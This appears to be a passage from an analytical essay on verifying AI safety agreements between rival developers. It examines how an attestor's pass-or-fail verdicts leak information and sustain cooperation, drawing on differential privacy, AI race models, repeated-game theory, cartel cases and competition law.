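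The meaning of silence also depends on what readers expect to hear. *No news is good news*, a model of firms that face lawsuits for hiding bad news, finds that markets react badly to silence when they expect good news and well when they expect bad news. If an attestor publishes only fails, a quarter with no publication reveals as much as a published pass, so publishing fewer documents in this way doesn't reduce the leakage.

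*Coarse Grades* offers an argument for keeping voluntary certificates coarse. It shows that when certification is costly, pass-or-fail grading can give the public more information than exact scores, because it attracts participants who would otherwise stay out. In an AI agreement, coarse certificates would bring more developers under the attestor's review, but only if those that pass can't publish their scores afterwards and start the unraveling again.

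### Refusing to confirm or deny

Alder can keep its silence from revealing anything by refusing every question outside the agreed report in the same words, whatever the true answer. If it denies having a training run under way when it has none and declines to comment when it has one, then "no comment" means yes. If it always declines to confirm or deny, Birch gets the same refusal in either case and learns zero bits from it.

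A true denial is sometimes useful to a developer. Alder might want to calm a regulator by saying that it has no large model in training, but its next refusal to answer would then look like an admission. A developer acting alone will find it hard to keep refusing when a denial would help, for the same reason that sellers with good news find it hard to stay silent. An agreement can remove the temptation by forbidding all signatories and the attestor from volunteering anything beyond the verdict.

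Late reports need a similar rule. If the attestor publishes all reports on one day and holds them all back when any is not ready, Birch learns only that another signatory's report is late. With six signatories, it could be from any of the other five, but with only two, Birch knows that it is Alder's.

### Adding noise to the verdicts

A refusal protects only what the attestor doesn't report. The attestor can limit what the verdicts themselves reveal by adding random errors to them. Differential privacy, which was developed for statistics about personal data, is a standard for doing this. A procedure meets it with parameter ε if, for any two neighbouring sets of data, no output is more than e^ε times as likely under one as under the other.

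Neighbouring sets usually differ in one person's record. For Alder, they could be two histories in which its level differs by at most one at every check. With ε = 1, the entire series of verdicts could shift Birch's odds between those histories by a factor of at most 2.7, for example from a probability of 50% to 73%. Each further level of difference multiplies that limit by 2.7, so Birch could still tell level 3 from level 14.

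Researchers call ε a privacy budget because each release of information uses up some of it. Roth (2011) explains in *The Sparse Vector Technique* that, with ordinary noise, the total privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of questions, or to its square root under a weaker version of the standard. With twelve monthly checks, each would get a twelfth of the budget, and the attestor would have to add twelve times as much noise to each result as for a single check.

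An algorithm called AboveThreshold avoids most of that cost when alarms are rare. Lecture slides by Wang reproduce the standard version, which an attestor could apply as follows:

1. The attestor draws one random error, adds it to the limit and keeps the result secret. The error comes from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero, and its average size is 2/ε.
2. At each check, the attestor measures Alder's level and adds a fresh Laplace error with an average size of 4/ε.
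3. If the noisy measurement is below the noisy limit, the attestor reports a pass and waits for the next check.
4. Otherwise, it reports a fail and stops.

The number of passes doesn't affect the bound on the leak, because every pass is checked against the same secret limit. Suppose Alder had been one level higher throughout. If the error on the limit had also been one level higher, every pass would still have been a pass. Shifting that error by one level changes its probability by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The alarm needs a further adjustment, because the measurement behind it may have moved up to one level the other way. Its own error may therefore have to shift by two levels, which adds another factor of at most e^(ε/2). The two factors multiply to at most e^ε, so half of the budget is used for the secret limit and half for the alarm.

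To continue after a fail, the attestor starts again with new errors and a new allowance, as *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes. The budget therefore limits the number of fails. According to *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026), the thresholds may depend on earlier answers, and this makes the method a defence against the four-question search. About half the answers in that search are fails, so it would soon run out of budget. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (2016) warns that some variants aren't differentially private, so an attestor would need to copy the algorithm exactly.

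### The price in wrong verdicts

Suppose the attestor should report a fail at level 9 or above, and Alder stays at level 5 all year, well within the limit. The noise can still produce a fail, and the table gives the chance of one under AboveThreshold.

| ε | Largest shift in Birch's odds between neighbouring histories | False alarm at the first check | At least one false alarm in 12 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
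| 1 | 2.7 times | 22% | 86% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 9% | 57% |
| 4 | 55 times | 1% | 13% |

With strong privacy, false alarms would probably cause a compliant developer to fail a check within a year. If privacy is weakened enough to make false alarms tolerable, Birch can move from even odds between neighbouring levels to near certainty, so the guarantee provides little protection. The errors also let some real breaches pass. With ε = 1, a developer at level 13, four levels above the lowest failing level, would have a 22% chance of passing its first check.

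*Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) gives a general bound on the chance of a wrong verdict, β = 2mc·exp(−αε/8c), where m is the number of checks, c is the number of alarms allowed, and α is the margin on either side of the threshold within which mistakes don't count. For 12 checks, one alarm and ε = 1, keeping β below 5% requires a margin of about 49 levels, but the scale has only 16.

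The method works far better for counts of many small things, because each one barely affects the total. Suppose Alder promises that fewer than 1,000 of its AI agents' work sessions each month will go unmonitored. Neighbouring records now differ by one session, and the margin of 49 is about 5% of the limit. The attestor could hide whether any particular session took place and still have at least a 95% chance of getting all 12 verdicts right, as long as the monthly count stayed more than 49 sessions from the limit.

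## Race models: what rivals do with leaked progress

A leak harms Alder only if Birch acts on it. Birch might rush its next training run, spend less on safety, or change nothing because it had already guessed what leaked. Formal models of technology races cover this choice, but their results conflict on whether rivals behave more safely when they know each other's progress.

### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

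*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster.

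When μ is large, skill matters more than corner-cutting. With μ = 4, a team that drops every precaution gains only a quarter of the gap between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level alone. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

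| Enmity | μ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Total ignorance is safest in every row, but Alder can test its own models, so the last two columns are the relevant ones. Public knowledge usually raises the risk, but lowers it when enmity and μ are both low.

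A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak. It can then win only if every other team is weak too, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. When capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety level at s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up and e is enmity. This keeps the leader just fast enough that the runner-up gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake it. Even very strong teams are therefore reckless in a close race, and the chance of one shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ, so public capabilities make the race more dangerous when μ is high. The result reverses at low enmity and low μ, because a small lead is then enough for full safety and most teams are weak and would take risks anyway.

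The same equations can be solved for a verdict, which reveals far less than full knowledge. Take two teams with full enmity and μ = 2. Each knows its own capability, and an attestor announces whether each is below 1 (a pass) or above it (a fail). If both pass, nothing changes, because each team's best choice is still s = c/2. If both fail, each learns that its rival is strong, so the best choice drops to s = (c − 1)/2 and the chance of disaster rises from 17% to 67%. If one passes and the other fails, the stronger team can be more cautious. But even if that combination carried no risk, the average over all cases would be 33%, the same as without a verdict.

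In this model, the teams race once and have no agreement with each other. The calculation therefore covers only the harm from a verdict and leaves out its intended benefit of helping to hold an agreement together.

### How luck changes the result

The strongest team doesn't always win a real race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) adapt the model of Armstrong and colleagues to two states and add luck. The first state wins with probability exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)), where k is a state's capability minus its safety level and m is the race's decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 in k gives a state a 52% chance of winning at m = 1 and 65% at m = 6. As m grows without limit, the leader always wins, as in the original model.

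Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m and enmity are both high. In an example with enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge makes the race safer until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

States compete less when they discover a wide gap and cut corners when they discover a narrow one. Luck weakens the second reaction because a small lead may not win the race, so a state gains little by sacrificing safety for it. When knowledge is private, states become more careful only slowly as m falls, and a weak state that takes large risks has a better chance of winning. The two models therefore agree where they overlap. Armstrong and colleagues assumed the most decisive race possible, the case in which disclosure does the most damage.

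Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that m is hard to measure, but suggest that it is high when developers expect fast progress or can see clearly how effort turns into results. In 2023 they cited experts who placed human-level AI decades away, and they warned against hype about rapid progress. AI has since advanced much faster than those experts expected, and benchmark scores have risen steadily enough for Epoch AI to fit a trend to them. By the paper's criterion, leading developers are now probably closer to the decisive end of the range of m, where it is dangerous for Alder and Birch to learn that they are level.

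### Warnings that speed rivals up

The states in these models observe a rival's capability directly. Birch would instead see a finding about safety and infer Alder's progress from it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models that inference. A laboratory has verified evidence that its system is dangerous and decides whether to warn the public. Its rival knows that advanced laboratories find such evidence more often, and decides whether to accelerate.

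In Ding's numerical example, the rival benefits from accelerating if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is at least 60%. Of all laboratories with evidence that would support a warning, 70% are advanced, so if publication were compulsory, the rival would accelerate after every warning. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they lose more if the rival accelerates. Only 18% of them publish, against 28% of the others, which lowers the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories to 60%. The rival then accelerates after 61% of warnings, because if it always accelerated, so many advanced laboratories would stay silent that accelerating would no longer benefit the rival.

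A compulsory verdict removes this protection, because a developer can't withhold a fail. Ding's results also suggest a remedy, which is to give laboratories the option of reporting confidentially to the people who can fix the problem. With that option, the rival accelerates after only 8% of public warnings, and the warning system reduces accident risk more than six times as much as it does otherwise. An attestor could likewise leave the details of a danger out of the published verdict and send them to those who need them.

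These percentages come from illustrative numbers, and the result holds only if the rival can still close the lead. News of an insurmountable lead would discourage the rival. There is some evidence that developers react to signs of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's own account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI may have been drawn to the problem partly because it learned that the problem could be solved. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes an earlier model in which one firm's early success helps its opponent by signalling that the task is easier than it looked. However, Ding says public records can't establish whether Anthropic's April 2026 warning about its Claude Mythos Preview model changed OpenAI's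 release schedule.

### When a verdict calms a rival

Secrecy can also provoke a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the missile gap of the late 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States built its own in a hurry. The United States had 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965.

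A credible pass at a limit of 50 missiles would have calmed Washington by removing the fear of hundreds, because the United States was well ahead. If the two sides had been level, the same pass would have revealed a close race. Sputnik, a public Soviet success, had that effect in 1957 and led President Eisenhower to give priority to a delayed American satellite project. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases show that both reactions occur but not how often.

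It is less clear what Birch would do if it learned it was far behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect most states in that position to give up the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But when people played a simplified AI race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), those who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

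Two recent models give stronger reasons to share information. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) implies that when one company credibly commits to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. An attestor could make such a commitment credible.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that each choose a speed between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. The risk of disaster rises as the more advanced firm moves further ahead of safety research. If internal models stay hidden for a lag L, a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. With g at half the maximum speed and a lag of six months, that lead equals three months of progress at full speed. Firms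 race regardless of the lag when the risk of disaster is very low, and can hold back regardless of it when the risk is very high. In between, under some conditions on the risk, they can sustain a slowdown only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh name embedded evaluators as a way to shorten it. Their earlier model, in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), similarly shows that when monitoring is very noisy, racing forever can become self-enforcing because neither firm can expect a timely response if it stops.

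### Inspections that expose the inspected

Checking compliance can be dangerous if it reveals too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state that might arm and another that monitors it. Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive, which sets a minimum level of openness. But inspectors may also learn where bases are weak or who might join a coup. Above some maximum level of openness, the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible.

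Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other states unconvinced that Iraq had disarmed, and it contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict between proving compliance and protecting security in arms negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War.

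The severity of the problem depends on which other secrets are kept with the evidence. Alder keeps its weights, training methods and security systems in the same buildings and on the same computers as the evidence. In Coe and Vaynman's model, some agreement would always be possible if inspection revealed no other secrets, which is the best argument for an attestor that releases only a verdict. The benefit depends on the attestor's security, since a thief who copied its files could learn as much as an inspector.

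Alder can weigh the loss of a trade secret to a competing company against the benefits of an agreement. But a hostile state that learns how Alder guards its weights might steal them or sabotage the data centre, and no later payment would undo the damage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists models, data and code as the information that most needs protection. A stolen model could be both a commercial and a military loss, so companies and governments may disagree about how much inspection is safe.

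States often avoided the problem by limiting only what they could watch from outside. The most successful agreement between the wars covered large warships, which spies could count without inspectors. Most Cold War agreements also relied on each side's own monitoring.

### What rivals can already see

Birch can also watch Alder from outside. It can test Alder's models on the day they are released. Alder's prices give some indication of what its models cost to run, though it may be selling at a loss. Its chip purchases limit how large a training run it could attempt, and satellite images show its data centres growing. Developers also disclose information themselves. Axios reports that Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80% of its internal code. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said a security breach had forced the company to pause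 model training. A bare pass on weight security would reveal far less about either company's progress.

A verdict therefore leaks only what it adds to this public baseline. Suppose Alder's latest release scores 160 on Epoch AI's index, and Birch believes that Alder's internal models are three to six months ahead of its releases. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, Birch would place Alder's best internal model between 163.5 and 167. If the agreed limit is 165, either verdict roughly halves that range, from three months' worth of progress to about a month and a half. If the limit is 170, Birch would learn nothing from a pass, but a fail would mean that Alder's best internal model is at least two and a half months of progress beyond Birch's highest estimate.

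The baseline is weakest for models that a developer has built but not released, which are the ones a rival most wants to know about. An agreement to slow down could weaken it further. If Alder releases fewer models, or keeps them in house for longer while evaluators test them, Birch's outside estimate becomes less precise and each verdict reveals more. A leak that looks trivial when the agreement begins could therefore be valuable to Birch two years later.

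## Repeated-game theory: binary, graded and delayed reports

Alder and Birch are in a repeated game: they interact every month, and each can respond to what the other did before. Cooperation can survive in such a game because a developer that cheats now risks losing the benefits of cooperation later. This threat works only if a breach becomes known soon enough and the attestor rarely reports one that didn't happen.

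### How soon a breach must come to light

Suppose each developer earns 2 a month while both comply, and a developer that cheats undetected earns 3. Once the attestor reports the breach, both race and each earns 0 from then on. The threat to race is believable because a developer whose rival is racing does best by racing too.

Each developer values next month's payoff at δ times this month's, where δ is the discount factor. Complying forever is worth 2/(1 − δ). Cheating for n months before detection is worth 3(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth no more than complying exactly when δⁿ is at least 1/3.

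With a discount factor of 0.95 a month, δⁿ is 0.34 after 21 months and 0.32 after 22, so detection must come within 21 months. If there is also a 10% chance each month that the race ends, perhaps because somebody wins it, and neither developer earns anything afterwards, the effective discount factor falls to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. Detection must then come within 7 months.

These deadlines depend heavily on how much cheating earns. If it earns t a month instead of 3, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1 − 2/t. At t = 10, the deadlines shrink from 21 months to 4 and from 7 months to 1. If a cheater can win the race before anyone notices, the threat of a later response doesn't deter cheating.

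### What false alarms cost

Those figures assume a test that never errs. Suppose instead that the attestor tests Alder every month, and the test raises a false alarm in 5% of the months when Alder complies and detects cheating in 60% of the months when it cheats. If one alarm is enough for a fail, a compliant Alder has a 46% chance of at least one fail within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). With six signatories, the chance that at least one is wrongly failed is 98%.

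Pooling the tests helps a great deal. Suppose the attestor publishes one verdict a year and fails Alder only if at least three of the twelve tests raised an alarm. A compliant Alder then has a 2% chance of failing, while a developer that cheats all year has a 99.7% chance. The chance of at least one wrongful fail among six compliant signatories drops to 11%.

The table shows Alder's expected total earnings under three rules, assuming that a fail ends cooperation for good and only Alder's own verdicts matter. With no errors, complying would be worth 40 at a discount factor of 0.95 and 13.8 at 0.855.

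| Rule for a fail | Compliant developer fails within a year | Comply, δ = 0.95 | Cheat every month, δ = 0.95 | Comply, δ = 0.855 | Cheat every month, δ = 0.855 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly report, one alarm | 46% | 20.5 | 4.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 |
| Quarterly report, two alarms in three tests | 3% | 38.3 | 12.3 | 13.6 | 9.9 |
| Yearly report, three alarms in twelve tests | 2% | 39.1 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 17.5 |

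At 0.95, the monthly rule deters cheating easily but destroys about half the value of the agreement, because false alarms soon end it. The yearly rule preserves nearly all of that value and still deters a developer from cheating all year. But the yearly rule fails when the race may end at any time. Alder then does better by cheating from January and collecting twelve months' gains, because twelve months is well past the 7-month deadline.

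Cheating that starts late in the year can last longer than twelve months. If Alder starts in October, it has about a 60% chance of getting through December's report and so continuing for 15 months. The 21-month deadline would still leave the attestor six months to write up its findings.

Brief cheating is harder to deter, because the rule allows two alarms before a fail. At 0.95, a developer that cheats only in January gains 1 and expects to lose 1.007 through the higher risk of a fail, so the yearly rule only just deters it. Publishing the report a month later would make this cheating profitable. The attestor could strengthen deterrence by failing developers after two alarms, but the chance of wrongly failing a compliant one would rise to 12%. The quarterly rule is also weak against brief cheating. At 0.855, a developer that cheats in the first month of a quarter gains 1 and expects to lose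 only 0.45.

How much this matters depends on the commitment. A developer could weaken security around its model weights for a month and then restore it. Hiding that it had trained a forbidden model would be harder, because the model would still be available to inspect.

The calculation also assumes that false alarms are independent from month to month. If the attestor misunderstands how Alder stores its access logs, it may raise the same false alarm twelve times, and pooling won't help. The attestor would have to find and correct the misunderstanding.

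### Why waiting can help

Pooling does more than average out errors. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) distinguish three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods over which players hold their actions fixed, and a shorter wait before accumulated information is reported. These are equivalent when players observe each other perfectly, but not when signals contain errors. In that case, a longer wait for the report can make cooperation easier.

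Part of the reason is that a player who doesn't know its results can't choose a safe moment to cheat. Suppose Alder learns its results each month. By the end of October, a compliant Alder has a 60% chance of having had no alarms. If it has had none, it can cheat in November and December without risk, since two tests can't produce the three alarms needed to fail. If Alder doesn't know its results, cheating in those two months raises its chance of failing from 2% to 19%. At a discount factor of 0.95, it gains 1.95 and expects to lose 5.9.

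A delayed report therefore works best if the attestor keeps the interim results from the developer as well as from its rivals. This is awkward for embedded evaluators, whose job includes promptly warning a company of dangers. An attestor could tell Alder at once about anything dangerous without saying how many alarms count towards the verdict, but Alder could often guess.

Delay can also be just a nuisance that players have to work around. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, ask whether players can still cooperate when news of each period's conduct arrives late. If every signal arrives within K periods, they divide the game into K + 1 interleaved "threads" and have the players treat each one as a separate game.

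If reports on Alder arrive up to three months late, the months fall into four threads. January, May and September belong to one, February, June and October to the next, and so on. In May, Birch responds to what Alder did in January and ignores what happened in between. Each thread is then a repeated game without delay, with four months between rounds, so its discount factor is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. In the example, a thread can sustain cooperation as long as its discount factor is at least 1/3, which again gives the 21-month deadline.

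The result holds for any level of cooperation that patient players could sustain without the delay, but it requires them to be more patient. Developers who think the race may end within months therefore can't rely on it. The result also requires every signal to carry a timestamp showing which period it describes. A yearly report meets that condition by naming the year, and needn't list the dates of individual alarms, which would reveal when Alder crossed a limit.

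Fudenberg and colleagues also study two harder cases, in which some signals may never arrive and no player knows what the others have seen. The players then have to wait until everyone has probably received their signals, and in one case they also exchange messages. An attestor that publishes to all signatories at the same moment avoids this problem.

### Punishing when nobody cheated

So far a fail has ended cooperation forever, which is a harsh response to a test that is sometimes wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) suggests a milder one. In its model, the firms in a cartel agree to produce less than they otherwise would, to keep prices high. Each firm sees only the market price, not what the others produce, and the price falls if a firm overproduces or if demand is weak.

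The firms agree on a trigger price. They restrict their output until the price drops below the trigger, then compete normally for a fixed number of periods (a price war), then restrict output again. Overproducing brings a firm more profit today but raises the chance of a price war. The agreement holds if the expected loss from price wars outweighs that gain.

Green and Porter derive a formula for the value of such an agreement. With the symbols changed to fit Alder and Birch, it is

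V = (c − r)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F) + r/(1 − δ)

where c is the payoff from complying, r is the payoff from racing, F is the chance of an alarm when everybody complies, and a race lasts T − 1 months. For Alder, c is 2, r is 0 and F is 5%. If a single monthly alarm ends cooperation forever, the agreement is worth 20.5 at a discount factor of 0.95, as in the table. If it merely suspends cooperation for two months, the agreement is worth 36.6. Two months are enough to deter cheating, although one month falls just short.

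A two-month suspension also deters cheating at 0.855, where the agreement is worth 12.8 out of a possible 13.8. For a fast race, this is better than any rule in the table, because it deters both steady and brief cheating and keeps most of the agreement's value. But it requires a published verdict every month, from which Birch learns much more precisely when Alder crossed a limit.

Oddly, no firm in the model ever cheats. Every firm can work out that cheating is unprofitable, so when the price falls, they all know that weak demand is the cause. They fight the price war anyway, because if they ignored a low price, the next firm tempted to overproduce would expect to go unpunished. Signatories to an AI agreement would face the same difficulty in carrying out a punishment after a fail that they privately believed to be a false alarm. They would have one advantage over the cartel, since an attestor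 can investigate a fail afterward, while the firms can't go back and check why the price fell.

The model assumes that the industry is stable over time, which AI development isn't. It also assumes that firms are back where they started when a price war ends, but developers that race for two months keep whatever they have built. A suspension would be safer if the developers withheld some benefit of the agreement, such as access to joint safety research, instead of resuming training at full speed.

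Green and Porter also note that firms may do best by giving up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer or shorter. The signatories of an AI agreement could similarly settle for a more modest slowdown than they would ideally like. Each would then give up less by complying, so a smaller threat would be enough to hold the agreement together.

### Whether finer grades help cooperation

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, shows that more informative signals expand the set of outcomes that players can sustain. He uses a strict definition from the statistician David Blackwell, under which one signal is more informative than another if somebody who had only the first could produce the second by discarding detail or adding noise. A graded report is more informative than a binary one in this sense, because anyone can turn grades into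 passes and fails.

In Kandori's setting, a graded report therefore can't make cooperation harder, because players who find the extra detail unhelpful can all agree to ignore it.

Graded reports can make the agreement worth much more than binary ones do. Suppose the attestor divides its alarms into "doubtful" and "clear breach". A compliant Alder gets a doubtful result in 4.5% of months and a clear breach in 0.5%. A cheating Alder gets them in 20% and 40% of months. The totals are 5% and 60%, as in the earlier test, so the test is no more accurate. But if only a clear breach ends cooperation, the chance that cooperation with a compliant Alder ends within a year falls from 46% to 6%, and the agreement's value rises from 20.5 to 36.5 at a discount factor of 0.95.

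The attestor could achieve the same result with a binary report by announcing a fail only for a clear breach. The grades were useful for showing where to draw the line. Once the attestor has drawn it in the right place, publishing the "doubtful" results leaks information about the developer and, in this example, adds nothing to deterrence.

### When hiding information helps cooperation

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion to Kandori's. In their account, giving cartel members more information helps them detect cheating and adapt the agreement to current conditions, but it also helps a member that wants to cheat to do so more profitably.

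They illustrate the third effect with two sellers who each load a cart with either ice cream or umbrellas before setting out for a park. If neither knows the weather, one can bring ice cream and the other umbrellas, and each expects half of a monopolist's profit. If a forecaster tells them the weather before they load, both bring whatever will sell and split a smaller profit.

In the main model, each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others'. A firm notices at once if a rival enters its market, and it can set its own price without knowing demand elsewhere. Rivals' sales figures therefore don't help it detect violations or coordinate with the other firms. They only help it choose when to invade another market and what to charge there. Under these conditions, the more precisely firms observe each other, the more patient they must be for the agreement to hold.

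One of their examples has ten firms and ten markets. When demand changes slowly, their formulas imply that a firm can gain at most about 10 by cheating for one period if firms see only total industry sales, and about 13 if they also see each rival's prices and sales.

The example of Alder and Birch can show the same effect. Suppose cheating earns Birch 4 a month if Alder is weak and 2 if Alder is strong, the two are equally likely, and Alder's strength doesn't change while Birch cheats. If Birch can't tell whether Alder is weak or strong, it expects 3 a month, and the attestor has 21 months to catch it. If a graded report reveals that Alder is weak, Birch expects 4, and the deadline falls to 13 months. In the faster race, the deadline falls from 7 months to 4. Leakage makes deterrence harder in this example because each clue about Alder's position lets Birch pick a better moment to defect.

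Kandori's result that more information helps applies when players base their behaviour only on public signals about conduct. Sugaya and Wolitzky confirm it if, in addition, everyone can already see the costs and demand that determine how profitable cheating would be. But when some of those are hidden, a report on a rival's past behaviour can reveal them. This leads to the conflict with Kandori, because a player planning to cheat will use such a report even if the others promise to disregard it.

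Neither result implies that transparency is always good or always bad. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that a middling amount of information can be best when better information both exposes cheats and helps them cheat. They also show that hiding information can be essential even if costs and demand never change, because an agreement may need to reward a firm in some periods and not others, and a rival that knew the schedule would time its attack accordingly. Their proof of the second result covers only discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, though they note that a more complicated construction would widen the range. The proof shows that the effect is possible but doesn't suggest that it is common.

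An attestor moves Alder and Birch closer to the conditions under which privacy is better. Because the attestor does the detecting, Birch doesn't need Alder's figures to find out whether Alder has cheated. A verdict on how Alder guards its weights gives Birch information about Alder's conduct but little about the best time to defect, whereas a capability grade gives Birch information about that timing but little about conduct. On this reasoning, the attestor should collect information in as much detail as it can but publish only coarse results.

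The attestor can also vary how much it publishes. *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) models an intermediary that observes market demand or costs and decides what to tell competing firms to maximise their joint profit. The best policy is "upper censorship", which reveals the state of the market exactly up to some cutoff and lumps together everything above it. An attestor might similarly give exact results when there is little to gain from cheating and a bare pass or fail when there is a lot. The signatories would then have to accept that a switch to a bare verdict tells Birch that the gain from cheating is large, though not how large.

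### What cartels did with their members' figures

Cartels are a useful check on this theory because they had to deter cheating without help from the courts. Several European cartels chose to share less than they could have. The members of the copper plumbing tubes cartel at first gave their sales figures to one person, who compiled them into a spreadsheet. From January 1998, a statistical bureau collected the figures and returned only totals. Each firm could use these to calculate its own market share but not any other firm's. In the plasterboard cartel, an independent consultant did the same job. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that these cartels were plainly illegal, so the members can't have been withholding details simply to stay within the law.

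The best-known example comes from isostatic graphite, a material used to make electrodes and semiconductors. At meetings on the Italian market, the participants passed round a calculator and each added its own sales, so they all learned the total without seeing each other's figures.

Yet the same European Commission decision shows that this privacy was limited. At the Italian meetings, members also told each other the prices they had quoted to each customer. At the cartel's international meetings, they reviewed individual firms' shipments and argued about who was gaining market share. In London in September 1997, the Japanese producer Toyo Tanso revised all its earlier shipment figures upwards, explaining that it had been reporting the weight of trimmed blocks. According to another member, the others "felt they had been misled". The calculator is therefore evidence that firms sometimes valued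 privacy, but not that a cartel could run on totals alone. The London episode also shows the danger of relying on self-reported figures, a danger that an attestor with direct access would avoid.

AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that served several cartels, is weaker evidence still. One cartel, which lasted from 1971 to 1999, was among makers of organic peroxides, chemicals used in plastics and rubber. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines members of organic peroxides cartel* (2003), AC-Treuhand organised the cartel's meetings from the end of 1993, produced pink and red papers showing the agreed market shares, and didn't let anyone take the papers off its premises. It also reimbursed travel expenses so that the members' accounts would show no trace of the trips. These precautions hid the cartel from the authorities but didn't hide the members' shares from one another.

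Taken together, the cartels slightly favour the theory. Three of the four that relied heavily on pooled figures also divided up markets or customers, as the model of home markets predicts, compared with ten of twenty others in the same survey. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that none of these relationships is statistically significant, and they acknowledge the simpler explanation that firms may report more honestly if their rivals won't see the figures. This applies equally to AI developers, who would probably show an attestor more if they trusted it to pass on less.

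Better evidence comes from inside a bidding ring that investigators later uncovered. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies this ring, which decided in advance who would win each auction. When the ring feared that a member would defect, it kept the planned winning bid secret from the designated losers, as the theory predicts. A loser that wanted to steal the contract then had to guess how low to bid, and risked breaking with the ring and still losing the auction. Laboratory experiments can test such predictions more cleanly, because the experimenter decides who sees what.

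### What competition law allows

The features that make a report safe for cooperation also made it look safer to competition authorities. From 1996, US agencies told health-care providers that they would not normally challenge an exchange of price or cost data if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. Companies in other industries came to treat these conditions as a safe harbour.

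The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023, calling it too permissive on information sharing, and the Federal Trade Commission followed in July. In December 2024 the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020), published before these withdrawals, describes the exchange of totals through a third party as legal. The withdrawals did not make such exchanges illegal, but they left companies to defend each one on its own facts.

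The old conditions are still a good guide to which reports reveal individual figures. A joint statement that all six signatories of the White House accord had complied would have met the rule of five contributors, but one about Alder and Birch would not. *Information exchange in cartels* describes a similar decision by Japan's competition authority, which refused to allow even totals for titanium sponge, a raw form of the metal, because the industry had only two firms and each could work out the other's figure.

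For AI developers, the loss of the safe harbour makes the content of a report more important than its format. A verdict on whether a company guards its weights gives rivals little they could use to raise prices or divide up customers. A report that includes launch dates, planned computing power or prices would be much harder to defend, even if the attestor published it late. (Delay serves a different purpose in banking, where it can protect a borrower from a run.)

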